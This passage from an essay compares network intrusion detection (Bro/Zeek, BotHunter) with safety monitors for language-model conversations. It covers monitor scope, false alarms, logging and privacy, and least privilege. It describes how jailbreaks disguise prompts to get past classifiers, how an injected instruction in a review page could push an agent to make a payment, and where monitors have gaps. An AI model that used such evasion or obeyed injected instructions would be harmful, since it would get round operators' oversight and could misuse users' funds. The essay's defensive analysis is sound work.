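BotHunter follows this advice, and so does Cisco, which adds one class of attack at a time to SnortML. The recent conversation monitors do too. Anthropic's cascade covers certain weapons, while Google's monitor and Iris Cyber Probe cover hacking. Google's security experts could therefore collect harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as one asking how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. Anthropic could give its testers eight specific questions and check whether they got answers.

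Neither company's paper compares a narrow monitor with a broad one on the same traffic, so the evidence for this practice is mostly that builders keep choosing it. Google reports that the probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, so narrowing the topic does not remove the hardest cases.

Narrow monitors miss everything outside their scope, and adding more of them adds more false alarms. Ten monitors that each flag 0.05% of harmless conversations could together flag up to 0.5%.

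### Separating observation from policy

Organisations forbid different things, and their rules change. If the rules are part of the program that reads the traffic, every change is slow and risks breaking something. Bro therefore keeps the two separate. Its "event engine" turns packets into neutral descriptions of what happened, such as that someone tried to open a connection and got no answer within five minutes. A script, written in a language Paxson designed for the purpose, specifies what to do about each event.

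Suppose an outside machine tries to connect to 30 of an organisation's computers in a minute. Bro's event engine produces the same 30 events wherever it runs. One organisation's script may raise an alarm after ten attempts, while a university that hosts research on internet scanning may only record them, and neither has to change the engine. To monitor a new kind of traffic, developers add a component that produces new events, and each organisation writes its own rules for them.

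According to *Experiences Learned from Bro*, the system had been in production use since early 1996. Later slides on Zeek's website show the same engine and scripts spread over a cluster of machines to handle more traffic. The system has lasted a long time, but nobody can say how much of that is due to this one design decision.

Anthropic's classifiers only partly separate the policy from the system that enforces it. The 2025 paper that *Constitutional Classifiers++* builds on describes a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, from which a language model produces training examples. Staff can change the policy by editing the list, but the change has no effect until they generate new examples and retrain the classifier. A text monitor that reads a written policy along with each conversation applies edits immediately, but it costs much more per conversation.

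A closer equivalent of Bro would record facts about a conversation and use short rules to decide whether to allow it. For example, it might record that the user asked for working code to break into a server, that the model supplied it, and that the account belongs to a security company. The rules could then allow this for verified security companies and block it for everyone else. Alarms would also be easier to review, because the reviewer could see which fact and which rule caused each one. But unlike a failed connection, which is a plain fact, "the model supplied working code" is a judgement that a classifier can get wrong.

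### Shared descriptions of attacks

Defenders can learn from each other's incidents only if they describe them in the same way. For ordinary computer attacks, the usual reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit. It lists attackers' goals and the methods they use to reach them, and gives each method a number, such as T1566 for phishing. Detection rules have a shared format too, called Sigma. An analyst writes a rule about log records once, and software translates it into the query languages of different security products.

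MITRE has a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it began in 2020, and published research or a documented incident supports every method in it. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* adds that the catalogue is available in a standard format that security software can read. The catalogue is growing quickly, and MITRE (2026) reports that a single project added more than 45 methods and variants and more than 20 case studies.

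Detecting an attack takes more than a shared name for it, however, and shared rules are harder to write for prompts than for log records. The YARA rules that Cisco writes for new jailbreaks are similar to Sigma rules, but they match wording, which an attacker can change. Companies could share the prompts themselves for others to train on, but a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers too, and prompts from real users may contain private information.

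These catalogues also make it tempting to count how many methods a product covers. According to a case study on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, which Sundar (2026) of MITRE links to, high coverage of ATT&CK methods can hide gaps in coverage of the different ways to carry them out. The same would be true of prompts. A monitor that catches one role-play template could be counted as covering jailbreaks even if it misses encoded requests and most other role-play.

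### Logs for later search

Every detector misses some attacks, and the operator may learn of one only weeks later. Paxson writes that after every break-in his staff searched the logs, sometimes several months of them, to work out the damage. Bro saves space by recording whole packets only where it has analysed the contents, and for other connections it keeps the headers or nothing. Zeek's documentation still lists well-structured logs as the default output.

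Gu and colleagues set aside the 60 reports that came from the two servers, which left 38 to explain. They could not investigate these 38 properly because the network was too fast for them to store all its traffic.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that applications built on language models log the conversation, the documents the model retrieved, where those documents came from, a short fingerprint of their contents, and what each tool returned. If a web page later turns out to contain hidden instructions, the operator can then find every session that read it. Comparing the fingerprints would show whether the page had already changed when each session read it. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a position paper that does not measure how many attacks such logs would uncover.

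Monitoring conversations threatens privacy much more than monitoring network connections does. Paxson named his system Bro, after Orwell's Big Brother, as a reminder that monitoring can violate people's privacy, and much of what it stored was only who connected to whom. A chatbot's log may contain someone's medical history or an account of their divorce. The log is also a target for thieves, and a court may order its release.

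An operator can reduce this risk by deleting logs sooner, but old attacks then become harder to investigate. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 would have been too short for Paxson's longer searches. Keeping only flagged conversations would protect most users, but it would remove the missed attacks that a later search is meant to find. An operator could also delete the text and keep its embedding, so that staff can still look for conversations that resemble a newly discovered attack. But embeddings are not anonymous, and Zhang and colleagues list exposed embeddings among the ways private data can leak. A reasonable compromise may be to keep full text briefly and less revealing records for longer, and to log every search staff make.

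### Limiting what a missed attack can do

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs for its task. A missed attack then does less damage. If an operator faces N attacks, misses a share m of them, and loses L each time, the expected loss is

N × m × L

Suppose an agent that pays invoices faces 100 attacks a month, its monitor misses 10% of them, and each missed attack costs $5,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a month. A monitor that misses 5% would halve this. If the agent instead kept the original monitor but needed a person's approval for any payment above $500, and each attack could obtain only one payment, the expected loss would fall to $5,000.

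Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a page of product reviews. An attacker has hidden a message on the page saying that the user has approved a tip and that the agent should use its payment tool. If the agent had no payment tool, the attack would fail even if every monitor missed it. The paper also lists tools with too much access, and publishing without review, among the things that make misuse of such applications possible.

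Limits like these are less useful for a chatbot that only answers questions, because the answer itself may be the harm. But a monitor can indirectly make a successful attack less valuable. To get past Anthropic's older classifiers, attackers had to break up and disguise both their questions and the model's replies, which made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly. It answered 49% correctly under one such attack and 32.3% under another, where guessing would give about 25%. Since the effect varied this much between two attacks, others may reduce the model's ability much less.

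The right limits also depend on how much harm an attack could do. Paxson's laboratory did unclassified research, and a break-in there usually wasted staff time and perhaps caused some embarrassment, so the laboratory preferred watching to blocking where possible. A company whose agent can move money or delete data has good reason to block more readily.

### What has faded

The general anomaly detector, used alone, has not become the main defence in either field, but it survives in a smaller role. BotHunter used one to look for unusual bytes in incoming traffic, but gave its alarms a weight of only 0.09, a third of the weight of a matching signature, so they could serve only as supporting evidence.

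Something similar happened faster with prompts. Some early defences against jailbreaks blocked prompts with improbable wording, like the text-based filter that caught every SAA prompt. In *SoK*, a review of such defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note that this works only against attacks like GCG, which add unreadable suffixes. Such a filter is still worth running alongside other checks because it takes little compute.
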